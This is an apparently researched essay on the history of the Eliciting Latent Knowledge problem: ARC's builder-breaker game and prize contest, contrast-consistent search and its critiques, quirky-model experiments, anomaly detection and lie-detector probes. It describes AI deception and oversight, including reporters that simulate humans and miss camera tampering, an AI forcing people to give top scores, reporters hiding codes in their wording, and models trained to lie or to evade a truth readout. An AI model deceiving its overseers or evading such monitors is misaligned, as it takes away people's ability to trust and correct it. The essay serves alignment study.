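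Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the right function. They expect a real predictor to be much messier than a Bayes net, but they argue that a good training method should not fail if a predictor does happen to work like one.

### Builder and breaker

The ELK report's research method is a game with two roles. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a possible world in which that method might go wrong, including how the predictor works there. The builder says what reporter they hope to get in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder may reply that the scenario is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new method.

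The breaker needs only one coherent world in which the method fails, even an unlikely one, and this is what Christiano and colleagues mean by solving ELK in the worst case. In that world, the reporter's answer must be plainly wrong about something concrete that people understand, and the model's latent knowledge must include the correct answer. Borderline cases of tampering don't count. The builder's method may use only slightly more computation than training the same system without a reporter.

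They set such a high standard mainly because a method that relies on people outsmarting the AI may stop working soon after AI passes human level, and there may be no time to invent another. They also thought the game was quick to play, since a researcher can try many training methods on paper in the time it takes to implement one, and there is a stated reason whenever an idea fails. Machine learning researchers had often told them that alignment theory lacked this kind of check on its progress, and they largely agreed.

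### Better labels

One proposal in the report puts a trusted operator in charge of the vault. She tries to tamper with the camera in ways that fool other people, and then labels the footage herself. Suppose that a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator thinks of three and uses one of them. An observer who studies the footage thinks of three others, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator labels it as gone. A reporter that imitates the observer now gets cases like this wrong, while the direct translator gets them right.

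The breaker answers with a better imitator. This reporter still reasons only with human concepts, but more thoroughly than any observer, and checks for all one hundred weaknesses. It does as well as the direct translator on the operator's labels, because the operator can't use a weakness that no person could think of. But the vault's AI can use such a weakness. It might corrupt the camera's memory through some property of transistors that people don't understand, and the imitator would then report that all is well.

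The builder next proposes using AI assistants to do science and teach people more about the world, with debate as one of several ways to keep the assistants honest. The breaker still has an objection, even granting that debate works. Training a network to make predictions may take far fewer resources than doing science that people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take far more resources to train. If resources are limited, the predictor may rely on facts that even a well-assisted person doesn't know, and the human simulator will miss tampering that exploits them.

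This worry differs from the problem of obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano had encountered, because even a perfect debate can leave people not knowing everything the predictor has learned.

### A preference for simple reporters

If better data can't separate the two reporters, perhaps something about their construction can. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, while the direct translator only needs to find where the predictor keeps each fact. The builder therefore adds a penalty for size, so that training minimises

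error on the questions + λ × (size of the reporter),

where λ sets how much size matters. Both reporters have the same error, so the smaller one wins.

The builder needs the direct translator to take fewer bits to write down (*t*) than the human simulator (*h*). The breaker points out that *h* depends only on how people think, whereas *t* depends on how far the predictor's concepts are from ours. If successive predictors represent a room as solid objects, then molecules, then atoms, then fields, the question "How many people are in the room?" takes a longer translation each time, while *h* stays the same. Eventually *t* exceeds *h*, and the penalty then favours the human simulator.

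Christiano and colleagues admit that this example isn't particularly realistic and that it couldn't go on forever, because the physical world has limited complexity. But other mismatches could have the same effect, and existing networks already look hard to translate. This argument would be weak as a forecast, but the rules of the game don't require one.

A penalty on computation time is a stronger proposal. The human simulator has to reason from the footage to a conclusion for every question, while the direct translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. The penalty favors the human simulator only if the training questions are easy enough that this reasoning takes little computation. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that a cleverly designed dataset would prevent this, and they left it as an open direction.

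Christiano and his co-authors were hopeful overall. He put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. A solution would matter well beyond the vault example. In another, comic example, an AI called Cakey learns to bake cakes for scores out of ten and ends up forcing humanity to award tens forever. The researchers hoped to extract Cakey's knowledge of the world without building a system that pursues high scores, and then have people use that knowledge to judge possible futures. The plan has several speculative steps, and they thought solving ELK was much of the difficulty.

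### The contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began offering money for ideas on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) on 3 January 2022. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required an entry to survive every counterexample ARC had published so far, but not to solve the problem. An entry that could be defeated only with a new counterexample would win at least $5,000. ARC also set aside $50,000 for an idea it had not considered that was either promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could email a rough outline and ask for feedback. ARC also gave a total of $11,000 to four people who had already suggested approaches.

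Recruitment was a large part of the contest's purpose. ARC wrote that it wanted to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing, not only to reward ideas that were new to it. A member of its board said more bluntly that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. The board member thought ELK suited newcomers because there was little earlier research to read and an entrant had to make only one move in a game with several worked examples, but warned that most entrants would spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blog post for general readers, the rewards also included a trip to California to meet the other winners and a chance of a job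 at ARC.

By 14 January the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had 30 proposals from 25 people. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in awards to eight of those people. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on ARC's board.

Most entries arrived in the month that followed. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from March 2022, reports a final count of 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The average prize was therefore about $7,800. Nobody received the $50,000, so apparently no entry met ARC's standard for a promising new idea.

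ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or counterexamples it had not seen. But most of the entries explored approaches ARC had already considered, and it had underestimated how often entrants would propose the same ones. About 90% of the entries fell into a few families, each with its own counterexample.

The most popular prize-winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers help another AI, for example one that has to guess the predictor's activations. An honest account of events in the vault should help more than a person's mistaken beliefs about them. The breaker's first reply is that the reporter can hide a code in its choice of words. Entrants who hadn't dealt with this got an honourable mention at most. Others limited the range of possible answers and required them to be consistent with each other. Against these entries, the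 breaker has to suppose that the reporter hides its code in claims nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave these entries prizes.

Another winner described a thief who raises a screen in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt and half as long on each later one. By the tenth attempt the screen goes up in about two thousandths of a second, between two frames, and the camera misses it. The direct translator gives much the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps. The breaker replies that the predictor may not store similar situations in similar ways. For example, if it stores them as lists of sentences, inserting the word "not" barely changes a list but makes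 it describe a very different situation.

Some entrants proposed starting with a predictor so simple that honest translation is the easiest thing to learn, then enlarging the predictor and reporter together in small steps. ARC noted that this resembles a common view among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early will stay honest because each update is small. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that at some point adds a different way of modelling the world. The reporter then has to learn a new translation all at once, and a human simulator for the new part may be easier to learn than an honest translation.

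Much of the judging relied on informal argument. ARC acknowledged that its decisions were fuzzy, that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that it had no doubt made plenty of mistakes. In the comments, one entrant objected that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to their proposal. An ARC researcher looked again, said he might have misunderstood the entry, and after a long exchange offered a new counterexample that he hadn't yet worked out formally. Such exchanges are a reason to be careful with the claim that the game gives quick and clear verdicts, but they also show how much attention an unknown entrant could get.

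### Prizes as a way to recruit

Christiano had helped run an earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize. In *From Announcement*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano report that its first round, in late 2017, drew more than 40 entries, and that they raised the prize money from $5,000 to $15,000 and split it among six winners. The number of entries later fell. LessWrong's page on the prize gives 40, 37, 12 and 10 for the four rounds, and lists a lack of prestige and the time it took to organise as bottlenecks.

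The ELK contest drew about twice as many entries in six weeks as that prize did in all four rounds. It offered far more money, but it also had one well-defined problem, examples of what an entry looks like, and organisers who wrote back, so the comparison can't show how much each of these mattered.

It is also unclear how many of the winners were new to the field. Abram Demski, one of the most prolific authors in Kirchner and colleagues' count of forum posts, won a prize, and so did Beth Barnes, Christiano's collaborator on debate. Someone said of the earlier prize that all its winners seemed to have been working on alignment full time or to have had financial support that let them do so. One winner disagreed, because he had developed his entry in his spare time while doing coursework and research on molecule design.

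The best evidence that ELK attracted people comes from a contest entrant who later reviewed the report on LessWrong. The reviewer had just moved to Berkeley, where ELK was a main topic of conversation in January and February 2022. People proposed training strategies to each other over lunch and dinner, and there were weekend retreats on ELK. For many junior researchers, it was a first chance to find out whether they were suited to theoretical work. The reviewer persuaded a friend from university to come and work on ELK too, and the friend stayed in Berkeley and later became a research resident at Anthropic. The reviewer guessed that at least 100 people engaged with ELK, and quite plausibly more than 500.

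That range is one participant's impression of one city, and the upper figure could be far off. The lower figure seems safe because 25 people had entered by mid-January and most of the proposals were still to come.

### Complaints about the report

The same reviewer complained that ELK was long and dense, and read like a paper without an introduction or a discussion section. People kept asking whether ELK was the whole alignment problem, whether the reporter would itself have to be superintelligent, and how anyone could build such a powerful predictor without it already having taken over. Christiano answered some of this later in forum comments, but by then a new group of researchers had formed their picture of alignment partly from the report. The reviewer also sympathized with the worry that so many people thinking about one problem had left less room for independent ideas. Another reviewer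 praised the report highly but admitted to giving up after the first few pages.

The worst-case standard drew the most substantial disagreement. The first reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how much they reduce the risk, and to ask whether a proposal improves the odds of an honest reporter by, say, 2%.

The standard had already come up in the comments on the contest results. In a spring 2022 comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Xu wrote that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a simple trick, but that he and his colleagues hadn't hit anything like a core obstruction. He put the chance of a full worst-case solution at maybe one in three, and thought ARC was unlikely to relax the problem until it found a fundamental reason why the original couldn't be solved. A commenter replied that this was a mistake because it excluded the most promising directions. In the commenter's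 view, training data generally doesn't determine what a model learns, so a solution has to assume something about the model's structure, and a method that must work for every possible model can't make such an assumption.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubted that ELK would help even if it worked on the systems it was designed for. He expects an AI's abilities to jump at some point through something other than ordinary training, much as human technology advanced rapidly through culture while human genes barely changed. After the jump, a reporter trained on the earlier version may be unable to read the AI's concepts. If the reporter makes the same jump, someone has to keep it honest during the change, which is the original problem again. Christiano and colleagues also worry about methods that break down suddenly, which is why they focused on the worst case. Soares objects that their approach assumes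 capabilities come mostly from the slow process of training, which he thinks leaves out the hard part of the problem.

Some forum users thought the exercise was irrelevant. One complained that a hundred pages of causal diagrams let people have very detailed discussions without addressing the danger that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do whatever it wanted. Another user replied that the diagrams were there only to make the argument concrete, and that most of the report covered simple strategies and why they fail.

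### Counting the posts

One LessWrong reviewer saw no need to call for more follow-up work on ELK, writing that the forum's ELK tag already showed tons of it.

On 15 June 2026, LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* tag page listed 109 posts. The right-hand column of the table shows how many of them have "ELK" or "eliciting latent knowledge" in the title.

| Year | Tagged posts | ELK in the title |
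|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from 14 December) | 3 | 3 |
| 2022 | 56 | 36 |
| 2023 | 20 | 3 |
| 2024 | 11 | 1 |
| 2025 | 14 | 0 |
| 2026 (to 15 June) | 5 | 0 |

The reviewer was right that people wrote a great deal in 2022. Of that year's 56 posts, 24 appeared between January and March, when the contest was running or had just ended. Judging by their titles, though, many of the posts are not new research. Three are ARC's own contest announcements, seven present proposals or contest entries, and five are introductions or summaries. Another nine, all from the last two months of the year, concern either ARC's later programme or contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of finding a truth-like direction in a model's activations without labelled answers.

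That leaves 32, and most of these are arguments about the problem. They cover whether ELK would be enough, how it relates to other theories, how hard it is computationally, or whether truth is even the right target. Some are clearly follow-up work, such as a March 2022 post that tried to improve on the report's penalties for bad reporters. But a discussion post written in an afternoon counts the same as a month of research.

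The tag is imprecise in other ways. It leaves out papers that nobody posted on the forum and nearly all the contest entries, since ARC didn't publish them and few entrants did. It also includes posts only loosely connected to ELK, such as one on decision theory that readers voted down to minus seven. People are probably more likely to add a tag while its subject is fashionable, which would exaggerate the peak.

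These faults can't easily explain the right-hand column. Writers who worked on the problem as ARC had posed it would presumably have mentioned it in a title sometimes, but only one did after 2023. The later posts are about related subjects. At least six of the 20 from 2023 discuss CCS or the paper that introduced it, and three of the 14 from 2025 are one writer's account of the obstacles in ARC's later programme. A December 2022 post about CCS has the highest score on the list, with 244 points compared to 230 for the ELK report.

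## What continued from the report on eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2022, nine months after ARC announced the results of its ELK contest, Burns, Ye and colleagues at UC Berkeley and Peking University published *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The paper introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way to look for truth in a model's activations without labelling any statement as true or false. Collin Burns regarded the problem as close to ELK, but he hoped that real networks have enough helpful structure to make it easier than ARC's game suggested, and he wasn't looking for a method that survives every counterexample.

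ARC kept its worst-case standard and moved towards pure mathematics. Far more researchers followed Burns.

### Contrast-consistent search

An ordinary probe learns from human labels, so it can also learn people's mistakes, as ARC's human simulator does. CCS instead relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

Take the question "Are cats mammals?" The researcher writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the model's activations for each text. One of the two texts is true, and she doesn't need to know which. Their most obvious difference is the last word, so she subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. She then fits a probe that turns each text's activations into a probability of being true. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

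consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. If it gives them 0.9 and 0.8, which can't both be right, the total is 0.49 + 0.64 = 1.13. Without the confidence loss, a probe could get a total of zero by giving every text 0.5. To answer the question, the researcher averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). In the first case that gives 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

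The losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true". A probe that gives 0.9 to every true text and 0.1 to every false one has the same loss as a probe that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues chose whichever reading was more accurate on the test questions. This uses a little information from the labels and means no probe can score below 50%.

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* reports tests of six language models on ten sets of questions, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to common-sense reasoning. The averages leave out one model because it had been trained on nine of the ten sets. On the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly gave 62.8%, or 67.2% after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, which is 4 percentage points below CCS. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Compared with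 the corrected baseline, CCS was almost 13 points better on T5, which accounts for more than half of the total gain, and 2 points worse on RoBERTa.

In the experiment closest to ELK, Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions before the real one to get the model to answer wrongly too. UnifiedQA's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed accurate on its activations (82.1% before, 83.8% after), as a method for reading latent knowledge should. However, most of the other models weren't misled, so the evidence comes from a single model.

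The paper was very well received on the forums, and OpenAI's alignment team was enthusiastic about it. One forum user later attributed this partly to timing, since ELK was still new and exciting, and partly to people wanting a formula for truth to work. Another thought many readers had overrated the experiments, and that Burns's ideas got much more attention as a result.

Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented something like what a person would say is true, and he didn't claim that CCS could separate this from a model's own beliefs. He hoped that a much more capable model would represent only a few truth-like features, perhaps one for what people believe and one for what is actually true. CCS would then be able to find them all, and a little extra information would be enough to pick the right one.

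### Testing what CCS finds

Fabien Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, reran CCS on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, keeping only question sets on which a labelled probe was at least 90% accurate. One result supported the method: a single probe trained on all the sets did about as well as a separate probe for each, so CCS was finding something the sets had in common. But untrained probes with random weights averaged 75% on some of the easier sets. Choosing the sign helps them, because it turns a probe that is right 30% of the time into one that is right 70% of the time. Roger recommended comparing CCS's accuracy with that of random probes instead of with 50%.

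Roger then tested how many truth-like directions there are. He trained 20 CCS probes in sequence, preventing each from using the directions in activation space that earlier probes had found. On UnifiedQA, the first probe was 92% accurate and the second 91%, and accuracy declined only slightly over the whole series. Burns had expected only a few such directions to choose from. Since combinations of good directions are often good too, Roger estimated that picking out the model's beliefs would take at least 20 bits of information, equivalent to choosing among about a million candidates.

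The probes were also less logically consistent than their training suggested. On new questions, their loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that assigns 0.4 to every statement (0.4² + (0.4 + 0.4 − 1)² = 0.2). They often assigned high probabilities to both halves of a pair, or low probabilities to both, but still gave the correct half the higher probability.

In the comments, a co-author of the CCS paper welcomed the experiments and agreed with most of them, but thought Roger undersold the method. Going from 75% to 95% accuracy removes four-fifths of the errors. The co-author also asked whether the 20 probes sorted statements in the same way, in which case it wouldn't matter which one a researcher used. That is a fair question about ordinary statements, but agreement on statements that people can check isn't enough for ELK, because ARC's two reporters agree on those as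 well.

Scott Emmons doubted that the logical losses mattered much. Burns and colleagues had also tried principal component analysis (PCA), a century-old technique for finding the direction in which data vary most, on the differences between the two activations in each pair. PCA has no term for logic, yet it averaged 69.2%, which is 97% of CCS's accuracy. The reason is visible in the formula for variance. Let x be the score of a "Yes" text along some direction and y the score of its "No" partner, each with an average of zero. Then

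Var(x − y) = E[x²] + E[y²] − 2E[xy].

The first two terms are large when scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term increases the total when x and y have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. So once a researcher has built the contrast pairs, a standard method already selects for roughly the same properties as CCS.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, confirmed that CCS and PCA usually make similar predictions. It also cites a finding by Levinstein and Herrmann that CCS sometimes learns features uncorrelated with truth. Its main result is a proof that the CCS losses can't single out knowledge. For example, a probe can set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 when a question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when it doesn't. Both losses are then zero for every question, although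 the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the number of letters is even. The same construction works for any other yes-or-no property of a question.

The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. A linear probe may not be able to express it, and training may not find it. That depends on which features stand out in the activations, so Farquhar and colleagues added features to test this. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS's accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of its 50 probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, sorted the prompts perfectly by the last word.

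The probe must have used a combination of word and label, which puts "positive" with "Banana" on the same side as "negative" with "Shed". Detecting "Banana" alone couldn't have worked, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get the same probability. The model's activations seem to contain many such combinations, most of which people have no interest in.

Another of their experiments is more relevant to ELK. The prompt now included the opinion of Alice, a character described as an expert on film reviews, and CCS learned to predict her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a subtler version, Alice dislikes capitalism and gives a wrong answer whenever the text is about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes reproduced Alice's wrong answers about companies but remained accurate on other topics. PCA was much less affected in this version.

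This looks very much like the human simulator, in a real model. Farquhar and colleagues are more cautious, noting that the probe in the simpler version may only register whether Alice's word matches the label. But they expect better unsupervised methods to have the same problem. Representing what various political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each of these sets of beliefs can be logically consistent. Burns's plan depended on there being few such features.

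Other researchers have since tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes how CCS prepares the activations, to address the problem of distracting features. Schouten and Bloem (2025), at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, rewrote CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution, and got similar accuracy. Neither group had any part in the original paper, so this is independent follow-up work, though on CCS more than on ELK.

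### Models with a second set of answers

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, took up the question most directly. On its project page, it credits ARC with identifying the ELK problem and describes its own work as building on CCS. The group needed models whose outputs differ from their latent knowledge in cases researchers can check.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. If the name "Alice" appears in the prompt, the model gives correct answers. If the name is "Bob", it makes a systematic mistake. On addition problems, for example, it adds one to the first digit of the sum, so it accepts 34 + 25 = 69 and rejects 59. The team trained probes only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested them on hard questions with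 Bob. This mimics a supervisor who can check simple, honest cases and has to rely on the probe for the rest.

Each probe's score was the chance that it rated a random true statement above a random false one. A probe trained to copy Bob's answers scored 0.53 on his hard questions, about the same as guessing, and one trained on correct labels for Alice's hard questions scored 0.87. The best method, an ordinary labelled probe on contrast pairs, scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between those two scores. The models evidently still represented the right answer in a form that a simple probe can read, even while giving Bob's wrong one.

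CCS closed 54% of the gap. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including hard ones that nobody had labelled, it closed only 15%, even though the ability to use unlabelled questions was supposed to be its main advantage. CCS did have the benefit of rarely following Bob's answers, whereas labelled probes sometimes followed them in the later layers of a network. But its results were fragile. On one model, CCS recovered nothing when the team varied the wording of the questions.

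These tests are easier than ELK, and that is hard to avoid. People know the answers to all the questions, so a probe that reports what a competent person would conclude gets full marks. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't run the experiment on questions human experts can't answer, because they would have no correct answers to compare with. In 2023, Roger and four co-authors published a related benchmark in which models learn to predict measurements that usually, but not always, reflect what happened. This setup resembles the SmartVault and its cameras, but scoring the benchmark still requires people to know what really happened.

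Burns had by then moved to OpenAI, where he was first author of a paper on weak-to-strong generalization. He and his co-authors fine-tuned a strong model on the imperfect answers of a weaker one, which stood in for a fallible human supervisor. Mallen and colleagues took their measure of the recovered gap from this paper. They describe its aim as finding out whether fine-tuning can bring out a capable model's knowledge despite errors in the training data. They saw a similar effect in their own models, which had trouble learning some of Bob's mistakes. Leo Gao, one of Burns's co-authors at OpenAI, had posted on the forum about ELK in March 2022.

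Burns and Jan Leike also contributed to *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), an Anthropic project that developed an algorithm for bringing out a pretrained model's skills without human labels. The algorithm was competitive with training on human labels at recognising common misconceptions, checking mathematical answers and judging helpfulness. The researchers also used it to train a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5, which outperformed one trained in a similar way with human supervision. This was an experiment, not adoption, but it is probably the closest that this line of work has come to a product. The work has also moved some distance from ELK, because it brings out a model's skill at a task without anyone having to work out what the model believes.

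### ARC's search for explanations

ARC returned to theory, and in November 2022 Christiano proposed mechanistic anomaly detection as a way around the translation problem. Suppose the SmartVault has run for a month under close guard, so everyone is sure the diamond was there. Each day, the predicted video showed the diamond because the same computation inside the predictor tracked the real one. Suppose also that a researcher has a formal explanation of why the predictor produced those videos. If the predictor one day computes the picture on a thief's screen instead, the video will look the same, but the explanation will no longer account for it, and the system will raise an alarm. Nobody has to find the diamond among the predictor's concepts, or even be able to read the explanation.

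The difficulty is defining what counts as an explanation. A mathematical proof about a large network is infeasible, so ARC wants something weaker, which it calls a heuristic argument. One example is an estimate of how many pairs of primes below one million differ by two, like 11 and 13. Of the numbers below one million, 78,498 are prime, or about 7.85%. If we start by assuming that whether n is prime has no bearing on whether n + 2 is, the estimate is 0.0785² × 1,000,000, or about 6,160 pairs.

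The first estimate needs revising because n and n + 2 are related. Two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, but n and n + 2 are both odd half the time, so the estimate should double. Accounting for divisibility by 3 then lowers it by a quarter, and the corrections for larger primes quickly become tiny. Together, the corrections multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, which gives a little over 8,100 pairs. The true number is 8,169. The same reasoning suggests that there are infinitely many such pairs, which mathematicians generally believe but nobody has proved.

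ARC hopes to create a formal language for arguments like this, which begin by assuming independence and change the estimate when someone finds a connection. It would then apply the language to neural networks, treating a network as one more mathematical object. A computer would search for the explanation while the network trains, guided by a loss that measures how good the explanation is. This plan relies on a conjecture that every surprising mathematical fact has an explanation not much longer than the statement of the fact. If the conjecture holds, finding explanations might not take much more computation than training the network.

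ARC has a second use in mind for such explanations, which it calls low probability estimation. A model might do something disastrous once in a billion uses, too rarely for any test to catch it. With an explanation of how the model works, researchers could estimate that probability without observing the disaster.

### Doubts from a former ARC theorist

A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and had stopped believing in this programme published three posts on its obstacles in spring 2025, with ARC's support. The posts are the fullest public account of the programme.

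He worried most about facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because of American political history, but inside the network this is just a regularity in the training data. Any explanation of the network therefore has to leave some facts unexplained. But if it can also leave unexplained why the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, it will not reveal a model that behaves well only in order to deceive. He wrote that the team tended to put off its hardest questions until it had solved the problem of where to draw the line between these cases.

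ARC's answer was to use the loss function to draw the line. One defender of the plan compared this to ordinary training, in which a network learns which facts to memorise and which to derive from general rules without anyone specifying them. The former theorist replied that training gets this right because doing so lowers the network's errors. A hidden tendency to deceive may not affect those errors, so something else would have to direct the search for explanations towards it, and he couldn't see what that would be.

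An ARC researcher made a more modest case for the work. He argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that applied convincingly to neural networks would very likely be useful for something, even if the full plan changed. He first thought ARC could develop such a framework without dealing with brute facts. After discussing it with others, he conceded that any realistic use in alignment would require dealing with them, since any model worth worrying about will have learned from real-world data. He still expected brute facts to be easier to handle once ARC had a clear notion of explanation, but agreed to work on both problems in parallel to some extent.

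The former theorist said that ARC's staff usually gave the ambitious plan a 10 to 20% chance of success, lower than the odds Christiano and Xu had given in 2021 and 2022 for a worst-case solution to ELK. The estimates are for slightly different goals, but the drop suggests that the people closest to the problem became less hopeful. The formal language for mathematics had low priority in 2025, and most of the day-to-day work was experimental and resembled interpretability research, the study of how networks compute their outputs.

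Very few people outside ARC took up the programme, perhaps because it was so hard to explain. Soon after the former theorist arrived, he volunteered to write public descriptions of ARC's plans because outsiders, including people considering a job there, knew so little about them. He worked on the agenda full time for fifteen months but kept postponing the descriptions because he could never make them sound right to Christiano and Xu. An outsider working in their spare time had little chance of doing better. The ELK report was much easier to take up because it gave readers a story about a diamond, a list of failed attempts and an invitation to make their own.

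EleutherAI was the clearest exception. Mallen and colleagues tried a simple form of anomaly detection on their quirky models, without the explanations that are the hard part of ARC's proposal. They recorded the outputs of their probes at every layer for Alice's easy questions, fitted a multidimensional bell curve to them using no examples of Bob, and measured how far each new question fell from the centre. On average, the best versions gave one of Bob's hard questions a higher anomaly score than one of Alice's about 95% of the time.

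The detectors may have succeeded partly by responding to the changed name in the prompt. On three sets of questions, the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice, so there was little dishonesty to detect, yet the detectors still told the two apart 69 to 90% of the time. A practical alarm would have to ignore harmless novelty, and one of the ARC researcher's main worries was that anomaly detection would produce false alarms.

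EleutherAI posted an update on this research in August 2024. LessWrong's ELK tag page shows 11 points and no comments for the update, and 138 points for Christiano's original proposal. Only those two posts and one by the former theorist have "mechanistic anomaly detection" in their titles on that page. As of June 2026, the page listed no newer posts whose titles refer to ARC's programme.

### Lie detectors and split personalities

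By 2025 most researchers with a similar aim called their work lie detection or deception probing. Their reason for it was more immediate than the one behind the ELK report, because companies were giving language models real responsibilities and wanted to know when a model was hiding something.

Much of this work derives from ELK indirectly, through CCS. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which favours detectors aimed at particular kinds of deception, cites both CCS and Levinstein and Herrmann's critique. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) also cites CCS, and describes a way to read out knowledge that a model won't reveal. The researchers' tests included models that are supposed to have unlearned hazardous information. They also successfully trained a model to evade the readout. They recommend using the readout alongside other checks in an audit.

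*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) is the broadest test, and its code is in a repository of the UK's AI Security Institute. Cooney told 31 open-weight models, with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, to lie for various reasons. Four kinds of detector all worked better on more capable models: two probes on activations, one method that used the probabilities the model gave to its answers, and one judge that read the model's written reasoning.

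Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. He had confirmed the beliefs from the models' reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. The probes and the probability-based detector did much worse on these models. Only the judge still did well, with an accuracy of 0.82 when true and false statements count equally. Cooney warns that this result is partly circular, because he had selected models whose beliefs show up in their written reasoning, which is what the judge reads. He concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

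Together with the evasive model, this weakens a hope that many people took from CCS and the quirky models. Those experiments showed that simple probes can often recover the truth when a prompt leads a model to say something false. Recovering the truth seems much harder when training has made the falsehood part of the model, which is the case ELK was about.

Split-personality training, which Florian Dietz proposed on LessWrong in March 2025, is a different approach with a clearer connection to ELK. It trains a model to have a second personality that takes over at a special marker in the text and reveals what the first one withheld. Like ARC's reporter, the second personality shares the network's internal computation and answers in words. Dietz published a longer research report in January 2026, and in March another forum user posted a study that removed parts of the method to see which ones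 mattered. Three of the five posts that the tag page lists for the first half of 2026 are about this technique. The objection from 2021 also applies to it, since training can reward the second personality only for confessions that someone can check.

### Follow-up on the subject and on the problem

None of these methods meets the ELK report's worst-case standard, and outside ARC hardly anyone was trying to meet it. The breaker can answer any probe by describing a possible world in which the network stores its knowledge in a form the probe can't read, or stores a person's beliefs in a form the probe reads more easily. In 2021 this was an argument about imaginary networks, but experimenters have since done the breaker's job with real models. Farquhar and colleagues found probes that detect a character's opinion, and others trained a network to evade a readout.

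The complaint that ELK had little follow-up is true only of the problem as ARC posed it. Outside ARC's small team, that problem drew contest entries, a few attempts in 2022 to improve on the report's penalties for dishonest reporters, and not much else. But within two years of the report, groups at Berkeley, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind were running experiments on the wider subject of latent knowledge, and the papers by Mallen and colleagues and by Farquhar and colleagues both cite the report.

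It is harder to judge how much credit the report deserves for this. Machine learning researchers had been training linear probes since at least 2016, and would surely have tried them on truth and lies eventually. But several of the people who did the work had taken part in the ELK discussion. Roger wrote an introduction to the problem in September 2022, six months before his experiments on CCS. Vikrant Varma, a joint first author of the DeepMind critique, had entered the contest with two colleagues. The critique's acknowledgements list Burns for comments on drafts, and Christiano for comments or conversations on its subject. The report seems to have given these researchers their question, and especially the distinction between what a model knows and what a person would say. Their methods came from elsewhere, and they could use them only because they had dropped the worst-case standard.

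## Activation steering and the MATS fellowship

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it is running, so that it writes something different, whereas a probe only reads the activations. Alexander Turner and four colleagues presented a very simple way of steering on the Alignment Forum in 2023, and other researchers were still testing and extending it three years later. Fellowship programmes supported several of the steps in between, so steering is a useful example of what a fellowship can do for an idea and which ideas are likely to get that help.

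### Steering GPT-2 with two words

Turner's team worked on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that was already old. To make it more affectionate, they ran the prompts "Love" and "Hate" through it and recorded the activations just before layer 6. They subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations and multiplied the difference by 5. Then they gave the model the prompt "I hate you because" and added the scaled difference to the activations of the prompt's first few tokens at the same point. The unmodified model continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", while the modified one wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

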